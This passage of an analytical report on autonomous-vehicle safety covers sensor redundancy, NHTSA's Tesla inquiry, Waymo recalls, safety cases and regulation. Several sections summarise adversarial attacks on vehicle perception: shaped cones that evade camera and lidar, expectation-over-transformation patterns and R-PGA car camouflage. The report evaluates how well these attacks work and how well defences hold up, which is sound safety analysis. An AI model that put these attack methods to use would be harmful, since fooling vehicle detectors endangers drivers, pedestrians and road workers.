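A radar helps less as the cameras improve. If the cameras miss only one obstacle in a million hours, the same radar prevents one crash and causes another. With still better cameras, it does more harm than good. Musk's argument is sound if the cameras are good enough and the radar is noisy enough, but the messages that Electrek quotes don't give the rates needed to check it. A developer who relies on the argument should state those rates. Showing that the cameras have reached one dangerous miss in a million hours takes about three million hours without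 such a miss, and that rate is still ten times the target of 10⁻⁷.

The software can also respond less drastically to a disagreement. If the radar reports an obstacle that the cameras don't, the software can slow the vehicle at once and brake hard only if the report persists. The radar then also serves as a runtime monitor. Its advantage over the scores in the previous section is that it can reveal a camera network's error even when the network's confidence is high.

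### Two sensors feeding one network

The way developers combine sensors affects how many failures the sensors share. In late fusion, each sensor has its own perception software, and a rule or another program combines the results. In early or mid-level fusion, a network combines the raw data or intermediate features before it detects any objects. This can make better use of weak signals from both sensors, but an error in the shared network can affect every detection.

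Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much protection radar gave five published fusion models. Two of the models detected objects and three estimated distances, using recorded drives from the public nuScenes data set. They disturbed one sensor at a time, applying eight disturbances to the camera images and three to the radar data. The camera disturbances included several kinds of blur, some resembling dust on the lens, and the distortion from an extra lens held in front of the camera.

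Even moderate camera disturbances severely degraded both detection and distance estimates, although the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar had much less effect, especially on detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models relying heavily on dense camera features, while filtering the sparse radar points and often giving them little weight. In a safety case, the radar in such a system would add hardly any protection. The system's shared fraction could be high even if the radar almost never failed, because the network makes so little use of it.

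The models are open-source research systems, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for any commercial vehicle. But it suggests a test for all of them, in which engineers disable or blur each sensor in turn and see whether the whole system still detects the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues recommend that fusion systems estimate each sensor's reliability separately, check the sensors against each other and keep working when one is badly degraded.

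Current designs differ in how far they separate the sensors. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar in the learned system described earlier. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has promoted a design called True Redundancy, in which one subsystem uses only cameras and another only radar and lidar. Each subsystem models the surroundings independently, so engineers can measure their failures separately and then count how often they coincide. Most leading Chinese car makers also combine several sensors and treat lidar as a safety reserve, according to 试驾备忘录. Tesla uses only cameras, so its network has no second type of sensor to ignore, but there is also no independent measurement to check its output against.

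### Objects made to defeat camera and lidar together

Arguments for redundancy usually assume that an attacker can't deceive every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects lidar, whereas a change of shape affects both sensors, so they started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the points on its surface. A program calculated how each change would look to the camera and the lidar, then adjusted the shape until neither sensor's network detected the object. The finished cone looked slightly worn or broken.

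The attacker needed full knowledge of the perception software. Cao and colleagues tested the attack on the camera and lidar software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. It succeeded more than 91 per cent of the time with three types of object, each tested in 100 recorded road scenes. Objects designed for one combination of networks also defeated other combinations in about 75 per cent of cases, so an attacker may not need the exact software in the target vehicle.

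They then ran the whole Apollo system in a simulator, with the car driving at 30 km/h towards a cone in its lane. It stopped for the normal cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered cone in all 100. Both perception pipelines missed the altered cone in every frame before fusion, so no rule for combining their results could have helped. The shared fraction from the earlier arithmetic was 100 per cent for this object.

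The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar mounted on a real car failed to detect a printed cone in 107 of 108 frames. To test both sensors, the team built a road at about one-seventh scale and placed a small printed cone at 20 positions. The sensors missed this altered cone at 18 positions but detected a normal cone at 19. At full scale, the positions would be only 3 to 3.5 metres from the car, too close for it to stop from 30 km/h even if it detected the cone. For cost and safety reasons, the team did not drive a complete automated vehicle towards the object. They also tested only fusion by fixed rules, so their results don't show how well the attack works against the learned fusion in many newer systems.

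Simple defences only partly stopped the attack. Smoothing the sensor data cut its success rate to 66 per cent without making normal cones harder to detect, and retraining one camera network with altered objects cut it to 69 per cent. Cao and colleagues suggest that placing sensors at very different positions, or adding radar, could make the attack harder. They don't expect radar to prevent it, because an object's shape also affects radar echoes.

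Later researchers extended the attack to radar. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes a single object that deceives all three sensors without any electronics. A smooth metal surface deflects the radar waves, a coloured patch misleads the camera, and the object's reflective properties disturb the lidar. The survey also describes the "frustum attack", which manipulates only the lidar data but keeps them consistent with the camera image, so a check for disagreement between the two sensors can miss it.

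Khan and colleagues found that only a few of the 48 studies they reviewed attacked fused sensors. They also simulate an attack that combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create an obstacle that isn't there. This would exploit a rule that the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, since the attacker needs to deceive only one sensor to stop it.

A second sensor still makes an attack harder. A printed poster may be enough to fool cameras, whereas the attack on camera and lidar took a specially shaped object and detailed knowledge of the software. But the developer can't multiply the two sensors' failure rates to estimate how often an attack would defeat both, because an attacker looks for the rare shapes that do.

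### The "Radar Saves Us" document

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility (EA26002) could provide evidence on what Tesla lost by removing radar. The crashes described earlier happened in conditions where radar has an advantage, but radar might not have prevented them, because the outcome also depends on how the software would have used it.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks about a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It requests internal communications about the document, supporting reports and test records, the source of the data, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

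Other requests would be more useful for comparing the sensors. NHTSA asks for:

- validation work in reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 change to cameras alone, and any comparisons between system versions or configurations
- the role of each sensor in every version from 2020 to 2026
- the greatest distance at which each version and its sensors detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately they measure relative speed
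- any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise

Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss. That is plausible, but Electrek acknowledges that it doesn't know the contents. The document could be a thorough comparison of thousands of drives or a short presentation about one incident, and the comparison would be much stronger evidence.

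The public may not learn which it is for some time. Tesla sent its initial response in the preliminary evaluation in December 2024 and asked for the marked information to be kept confidential, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). A later response has no public version, as NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September 2026 for the requests about "Radar Saves Us" and the validation of the 2021 change, but not for those about sensor roles and detection distances. By early December, no public reply about the document or the 2021 change appeared to be available.

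### A comparison that could settle the dispute

Waymo's low crash rates can't show whether a second sensor makes cars safer, because its cars differ from Tesla's in much more than their sensors. Waymo's cars drive without a human supervisor, on urban roads mapped in advance, and use different software. A fair comparison needs similar cars on the same roads, radar assigned to them at random, and software properly developed for each set of sensors.

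Suppose that camera-only cars crash into undetected obstacles once every million hours, and that radar would halve the rate. The developer would need about 68 crashes in total, or roughly 45 million hours of driving with radar and the same without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Tesla's customers drive about 4.4 million hours a day by the figure given earlier. If FSD drove a tenth of those hours and half the cars had working radar, the comparison would take about seven months. It should also count collisions caused by unnecessary braking, since Musk's argument implies that there would be more of them with radar.

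The 2021 change allows an easier but weaker comparison of older cars with radar and newer ones without it. NHTSA asked Tesla in 2023 how many of its cars had cameras but no radar, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023). The comparison is valid only for periods when the older cars' software used the radar. Analysts would also have to adjust for differences in computers, cameras, weather and drivers.

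A developer can learn much of this without waiting for crashes by fitting radar and lidar to a random sample of camera-only cars and recording the sensors' data without using it to control the car. A thousand cars driven for two hours a day would collect 730,000 hours of data in a year. At the failure rate assumed above, that would include about 73 dangerous camera failures. This is enough to tell whether the second sensor also fails in about 5 per cent of those cases or in half of them, but far too few to show that it does so in less than 0.1 per cent. The recordings would also show how often the second sensor reports obstacles that don't exist, the other rate needed to decide whether cameras alone are safer.

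## The case for staged release and monitoring in service

Developers can record what their cameras miss in traffic only once the cars are on the road. Supporters of staged release apply the same reasoning to the whole safety case. Before release, nobody can measure the size of a distribution shift or how well a monitor detects objects nobody has imagined, so no limit on u r_U calculated then can be fully trusted. The developer should therefore start with few vehicles in easy conditions, state in advance which observations would prove the safety case wrong, and revise the case when they occur.

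The best-known advocate of this view is Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. UL 4600 requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design, road test or failure rate. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, and it requires independent assessment and checks throughout the vehicle's life. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* proposes that a developer may release a vehicle with less statistical confidence than traditional methods require, provided the developer then monitors it more strictly and has a safety culture in which people act on the results.

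Staging limits harm even if r_U is unknown. Suppose that one driving hour in 10,000 includes an unmodelled input and that, in the worst case, every such hour causes one harmful event. Five shuttles driving ten hours a day cover 1,500 hours in a month, so they would cause an average of 0.15 harmful events a month. A fleet of 4,000 vehicles driving the same daily hours would cause 120 a month. The expected harm from any flaw is the rate of harm it causes per hour, times the hours the fleet drives each day, times the days until engineers notice the flaw and stop it. A small fleet reduces the daily hours, and good monitoring reduces the number of days.

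### Claims that driving can falsify

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold that the developer links to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence contradicts the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. Ordinary performance figures have no such link, so a drop in a detector's average precision from 0.92 to 0.91 may not contradict anything in the safety case.

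In the stationary-car example, the bound of about 1 in 10,000 per approach holds only if misses in successive frames are independent, an assumption that an SPI can monitor. If the assumption is true and the detector misses the car in 5 per cent of frames, it should also miss it in about 5 per cent of the frames that follow a miss. The shuttle company can check this on every drive. Once a shuttle is close enough to confirm that a parked car is there, software can search the log for earlier frames in which the detector missed it. If the detector misses the car in 60 per cent of the frames that follow a miss, the assumption is false and the bound no longer holds, even if no shuttle has hit anything.

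Another SPI could count late detections. Suppose the safety case allows a larger fleet to detect one stationary car in 100,000 too late for normal braking, and the fleet approaches 200,000 such cars a week. An average of two late detections a week is acceptable. If the company sets the threshold at eight a week, chance alone will trigger it roughly once in 17 years. If a software update triples the true rate to six a week, the fleet will cross the threshold after about four weeks on average, with about 24 late detections by then. A lower threshold would reveal the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

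UN experts distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a European Commission paper from October 2026 tested two leading indicators on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

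Such indicators can reveal risky driving, but a camera-only vehicle calculates both from what its cameras detect. If they miss the polished trailer, the log shows an open road and a comfortable distance. An SPI for missed objects needs other information, such as a later view from closer up, another sensor or a report from someone outside the vehicle.

### How Waymo and Aurora argue for a release

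Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The aim is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase from vehicle safety standards for keeping risk at a level society accepts. Engineers look for hazards in the system's architecture, the vehicle's behavior in traffic and the daily running of the service. They also assess how credible the argument and its evidence are.

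In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Waymo proposes twelve criteria for approving a software release. Engineers compare the vehicle's collision avoidance with that of a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. They also estimate how often vehicles running the new software would crash and how severe the crashes would be. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules and problems found in service. People then weigh the results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can examine the method, but it is harder for them to check how Waymo applies it because they do not see the evidence behind each release.

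Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published its Safety Case Framework in 2021. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe to operate on public roads. To support it, Aurora has to show that the vehicle drives proficiently, remains safe when a component fails, and copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. It also has to show that it keeps improving the system and that the company is trustworthy. As part of the claim about improvement, Aurora must evaluate and resolve the safety problems it finds, so the safety case would no longer hold if it ignored one. Aurora selects the claims that apply to each stage, because a lorry with a safety driver needs a different argument from one with an empty cab.

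### Two cars and one towed pickup truck

Waymo's recalls show what this kind of monitoring finds. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its vehicles and can often update all of them before it files the notice. The vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the recalls do not show how often cameras alone would fail.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured.

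According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup was not in line behind the tow truck. The report does not mention any failure to detect the pickup, so the error seems to lie in motion prediction, which connects perception to planning. Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA four days after they happened, began installing new software on 20 December and had updated all the affected vehicles by 12 January. It filed the recall of 444 vehicles in February.

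Perception played a larger part on 21 May 2024, when a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision required three conditions at once: the perception system gave the pole a low damage score, the map lacked a hard road edge beside it, and no other object nearby would have made the car steer clear. Waymo corrected the software and the map across its 672 vehicles within 16 days. The sensors had presumably detected the pole, since it received a score, so another sensor might not have helped.

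### School buses and an unrelated update

A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a function that made them move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. With the new predictions, a car stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The car had recognised the bus, so the failure was again in prediction and planning.

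According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers analysed why cars were passing stopped school buses more often and found the cause. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

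The rising rate worked as an SPI should, since it led engineers to the cause before a car hit a child. But the case is also a warning about modular safety arguments. Salay and colleagues hoped that retraining a detector would require new tests only of its error rates. At Waymo, an update to one component made an older function dangerous.

Incidents continued after the correction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says the Austin school district reported five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The agency found that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. The safety case therefore could not treat the problem as solved, although this finding does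 not prove that the rate stayed the same, because the later period was much longer and more people were watching for incidents.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway case is a clearer example of how an unexpected failure can recur in a different form. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones, six times in all. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these entries to a failure to recognise the signs, which is a perception failure. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

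On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. This time, according to the filing, the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone, which leaves open whether planning, perception or both failed. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

The remedy addressed both possibilities. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance. It began updating the 3,871 affected vehicles on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

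*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A Waymo car also tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. After California barred the company from the state's freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final remedy by the end of November, but it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

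It is hard to choose a trial period that would have revealed the problem in time. Because several cars met the same closures, the 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days, within a 38-day period. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would have needed more than five weeks of similar driving without another such day to show that such days had become rarer. The incidents that Rivers lists start 14 weeks after the return to freeways. If there were none before that, the new software would have passed a five-week trial and failed later.

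### What the UN rules require

The votes of 24 June 2026 covered two sets of rules. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no such mutual recognition (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

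Neither set of rules binds manufacturers everywhere yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185, which fails if more than a fifth of them do. Under the 1998 agreement, each country starts its own process for adopting some or all of the rules and gives written reasons if it cannot.

The manufacturer must submit a safety case showing that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It also needs an audited safety management system. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a co-chair of the drafting group telling a UN session in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and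 reporting in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This is close to the approach of UL 4600.

A separate guidance document explains how to define the ODD, structure the safety case and carry out confirmatory tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Assessors use these tests to check the manufacturer's claims, choosing scenarios to suit the system, its ODD and the safety case. Under a European Commission proposal for the guidance, the scenarios may lie within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

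Tests outside the ODD can show whether a vehicle recognises an excluded condition and responds safely. If the shuttle's ODD excludes rain, an assessor could start a drive on a dry track, turn on sprinklers and see whether the shuttle stops. The assessor may also think of conditions that the developer overlooked.

Drafting the rules showed how hard it is to decide in advance what a vehicle must respond to. An annex to the regulation describes animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, but experts disagreed over whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals. Some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments*.

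After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, and the vehicles must store safety-relevant data. The guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE proposes that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if its combined frequency and severity within the declared ODD are high enough. That would spare authorities many trivial cases, but it could also delay action on a new kind of problem, because after a single event nobody knows how often it will occur.

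Authorities may have to apply Regulation 185 before they agree on how to interpret it. The regulation should take effect in January 2027, but the UN forum will not vote on the guidance until March at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching provisions for assessing them. Japan has asked the working group to consider end-to-end systems separately, partly because investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. If they cannot find it, the developer cannot tell which claim in the safety case was wrong.

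### China and the United States

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers cars, buses and lorries at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the system handles the fallback itself. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

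According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the fallback rules, if the person in a Level 3 vehicle does not take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop in its lane. It must switch on its hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate the system without restarting the vehicle. An assessor can test rules this specific more easily than a general claim that the risk is acceptable.

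The United States voted for the global regulation but has no federal rule that requires a safety case. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and press for recalls afterwards. In July 2026 the agency began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and construction zones. The comment period runs until July 2027.

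NHTSA also plans binding requirements. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and objective tests for them. A manufacturer should then "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. Meanwhile, NHTSA is removing rules written for human drivers and has proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

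Objective tests would make it harder for a manufacturer to hide a weak vehicle behind a well-written safety case. A test with closed ramps and cones might have caught some of Waymo's failures in April and May. But the certainty Morrison describes applies only to the tests themselves. A developer could pass every test and still know little about u r_U, because the tests are another written list.

American states add their own controls. California requires a company to get a permit before deploying automated vehicles and to apply for an amendment to change its operating limits. This system let the state extend one part of Waymo's service and stop another. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo's larger service area and new vehicle. Three months later, California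 barred the company from freeways.

### Who bears the risk of learning

The obvious objection to staged release is that it puts other people at risk while the developer learns. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, construction workers behind a row of cones have not chosen to be near it. California's motor vehicle department justified its ban by citing the workers and equipment in the zones that Waymo's cars had entered. Waymo reported no injuries from those entries, but that may have been partly luck.

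Supporters reply that delaying release also leads to deaths. Waymo's vehicles have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, so keeping them off city streets until every unexpected input is known would probably result in more injuries. This argument is strong for the service as a whole but weaker for a particular failure. Average risk can be low even when schoolchildren or road workers face a higher risk, and Koopman has argued that a developer should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups. A safety case therefore needs SPIs for these groups as well as for the whole fleet.

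Shared software makes the objection more serious. When one human driver misjudges a towed pickup, the next usually doesn't, but both Waymo cars made the same mistake with the same truck. Seven cars entered the construction lanes on one day in May. A flaw can also spread faster than a bad habit among human drivers, because a software update reaches thousands of vehicles within weeks.

The best argument for staged release is that developers and regulators can limit exposure at each stage and tighten the limit later. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from using faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no final remedy, but the restrictions reduced its 3,791 vehicles' exposure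 to the hazard while engineers looked for one. A company whose customers own the cars has less control, as the Tesla investigation illustrates.

A cap has no effect unless someone applies it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions between Waymo cars and chains, gates or similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024. Waymo had identified the problem as "an area for improvement" before NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024, and it improved the software in steps. Nobody was injured, and the whole fleet had the final correction by 26 December 2024, two years after the first collision. Under UL 4600's approach, the developer should decide in advance how many such collisions would contradict the safety case and what restriction would follow.

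Small stages also miss rare flaws. If a flaw causes a dangerous event once in 100,000 hours, a stage of 10,000 hours has a 90 per cent chance of ending without one. A fleet of 4,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would have such an event about every two and a half days. The school-bus fault was similar, with the first known event coming only after most of the fleet had the new software. Developers could reduce the danger by keeping part of the fleet on the previous version for longer. If only the cars with the new software start passing school buses, engineers will quickly know to look at the update, and fewer cars will have the fault in the meantime.

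Regulators can set minimum distances for each stage. California's planned rules for heavy lorries require 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before commercial service, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. By the 3/n rule, 500,000 miles without an injury crash would put the rate below six per million miles. The human benchmark for Waymo's cities is 3.77 per million miles, so that record would not show that the lorries are as safe as human drivers there. Testing over that distance would probably reveal flaws that cause a crash every 100,000 miles, while the safety driver or the small size of the fleet still limits the harm.

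## Whether adversarial objects defeat real vehicles from changing viewpoints and in changing light

Half a million test miles are unlikely to include even one object built to fool the cameras. Researchers can build such objects and measure how often an encounter with one causes harm, which is closer to r_U. They cannot measure u this way, because it depends on the attackers.

The published results look contradictory. Researchers have made detectors miss cars, signs and people in most of the images they tested, but when a team tried well-known attacks on four ordinary cars, nearly all the attacks failed.

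### From a file to an object

An attacker who alters an image file controls every pixel that the network receives, but an adversarial object has to be printed or painted, and the camera sees it from a different position in every frame. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) note in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that distance and angle change as the vehicle approaches, and that light and weather change the colours. They add that the attacker cannot control the background, the camera may not register very faint changes, and printers reproduce some colours badly. Motion can also blur the pattern. A stop sign appears four times as wide at 10 metres as at 40, so details that matter up close may vanish at a distance.

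To fool a network with a file, the attacker looks for an altered image x′, close to the original x, that maximises log P(y | x′), where y is the wrong answer the attacker wants. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced this single image with a whole range of views. Let t be a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of light, drawn from a chosen distribution T. The attacker now maximises

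E_{t∼T} [log P(y | t(x′))]

while keeping the average visible difference between t(x′) and t(x) small. This is called expectation over transformations. The result is one pattern that works on average over all the views in T.

Researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle and photographed it 100 times from many angles. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in only two. The classifier also labelled a baseball, designed to pass for an espresso, as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

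The method has two limits that matter on a road. Making an attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the object. The attacker also has to guess the distribution T, because knowing the true one would require a perfect model of light, printing and cameras. A pattern that works on the simulated views can therefore fail on the real ones, which is much the same problem that a developer faces when testing in simulation.

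### From stickers to whole cars

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The network they targeted misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the frames filmed from a moving car. But that network was a classifier, which names the sign in an image already cropped to it. A vehicle needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in the whole scene.

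In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common detectors on the same photographs and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as clean ones. They argued that close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector also places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern shifts within the box. They saw no evidence at the time that any object could fool a detector over a wide range of views.

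Within two months, three of the same four researchers fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), including with physical objects, although they had to change the objects' appearance a great deal. The conclusion of their first paper was correct for the stickers it tested but did not hold for this new attack.

Later patterns have become less conspicuous or more reliable. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed only the edges of traffic signs and reached success rates of up to 90 per cent against sign-recognition networks. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test in which a pedestrian wore an A4 sheet on the chest and was filmed from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. The detector was over 90 per cent confident that it saw a person when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when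 the sheet carried the printed pattern. The approach from 20 metres takes about ten seconds at that speed, so the detector missed the person for many frames in a row. However, the footage was filmed on a phone, and the detector was not connected to the car's brakes.

A flat patch disappears from view when the camera moves around the object, so many researchers have turned to patterns that cover a whole car.

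### R-PGA and the worst viewpoint

A pattern that works on average can still fail from one direction, and that can be enough to make an attack fail. Suppose a vehicle takes 55 frames to approach a parked car, and its tracker registers an object after three detections in a row. If a pattern hides the car in a random 90 per cent of frames, the tracker registers the car in only about 5 per cent of approaches. If the pattern hides the car in the same share of frames but the detections always come in one run of five or six, the tracker registers the car every time.

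Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, address this weakness. Their pattern has to work across different camera heights, directions, distances and kinds of light. Instead of minimising the average of the detector's success L over these configurations c, they aim at the worst one for the attacker:

min over patterns of max over c of L(pattern, c)

Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too much computing, so they use a smooth approximation that gives the worst configurations the most weight.

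Lou and colleagues tested the pattern on a simulated car in 4,320 images, covering every combination of six kinds of weather, four distances between 5 and 20 metres, ten camera angles from level to directly overhead, and 18 directions around the car. Across six detectors, the pattern lowered mean average precision from 0.613 to 0.068. The best of eight earlier methods lowered it to 0.133. The pattern was designed using only one of the six detectors, YOLOv3, so the result also shows that it transfers to other networks. It transferred much less well to two newer and larger models, lowering precision from 0.899 to 0.742 for DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 for GLIP.

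The physical trial of R-PGA used printed stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi and about 1,200 photographs for each pattern compared. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision for R-PGA and two earlier patterns, GCAC and ACTIVE.

| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
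| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

GCAC works well in normal light but hardly at all in low light, while R-PGA keeps most of its effect. Even so, the detector does about twice as well against R-PGA in low light as in normal light. Lou and colleagues state that R-PGA leads the best competitor by 0.061, but the lead is only 0.044 when calculated from ACTIVE's average.

We can learn little from the trial about what a car's camera would see. The photographs were taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres at full size, and at angles of 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal. At full size, the camera would be between about 2.4 metres and more than 10 metres above the car, whereas a camera behind a windscreen looks at the car ahead almost horizontally. The simulation did include level views, but only up to 20 metres away, and the shuttle in the earlier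 examples has to detect a stationary car from about 26 metres. YOLOv3, the only detector in the physical trial, dates from 2018. R-PGA is good evidence that one pattern can still work when viewpoint and light change, but not yet that a painted car would cause a crash.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, each with a camera-based system that recognises signs and displays them to the driver. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both, which gave five functions to attack.

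The team chose three attacks designed to hide a sign and produced each with two publicly available networks, since they had no access to the cars' own software. They tested the six resulting patterns against five functions, driving each of the 30 combinations three times. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. The overall success rate of the attacks was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original researchers transferred their attacks to other networks. One attack with a reported success rate of 89.8 per cent, which had also worked on an unnamed commercial car, had no effect on any of the four cars tested.

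The other two combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One of these attacks had originally transferred to other networks less than 20 per cent of the time, so published success rates sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated how well attacks worked on real cars.

With only three runs, an attack that really works 63 per cent of the time would still fail every time in one case out of twenty. The team estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they count every car sold by five brands and tested only one model from each of four. The cars' low failure rate was measured only at 5 mph, on a car-park roof on sunny afternoons.

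### Signs that a car remembers

One reason for the low success rate may be that many cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there and cleared it from memory only after passing its position. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds if it is no longer detected.

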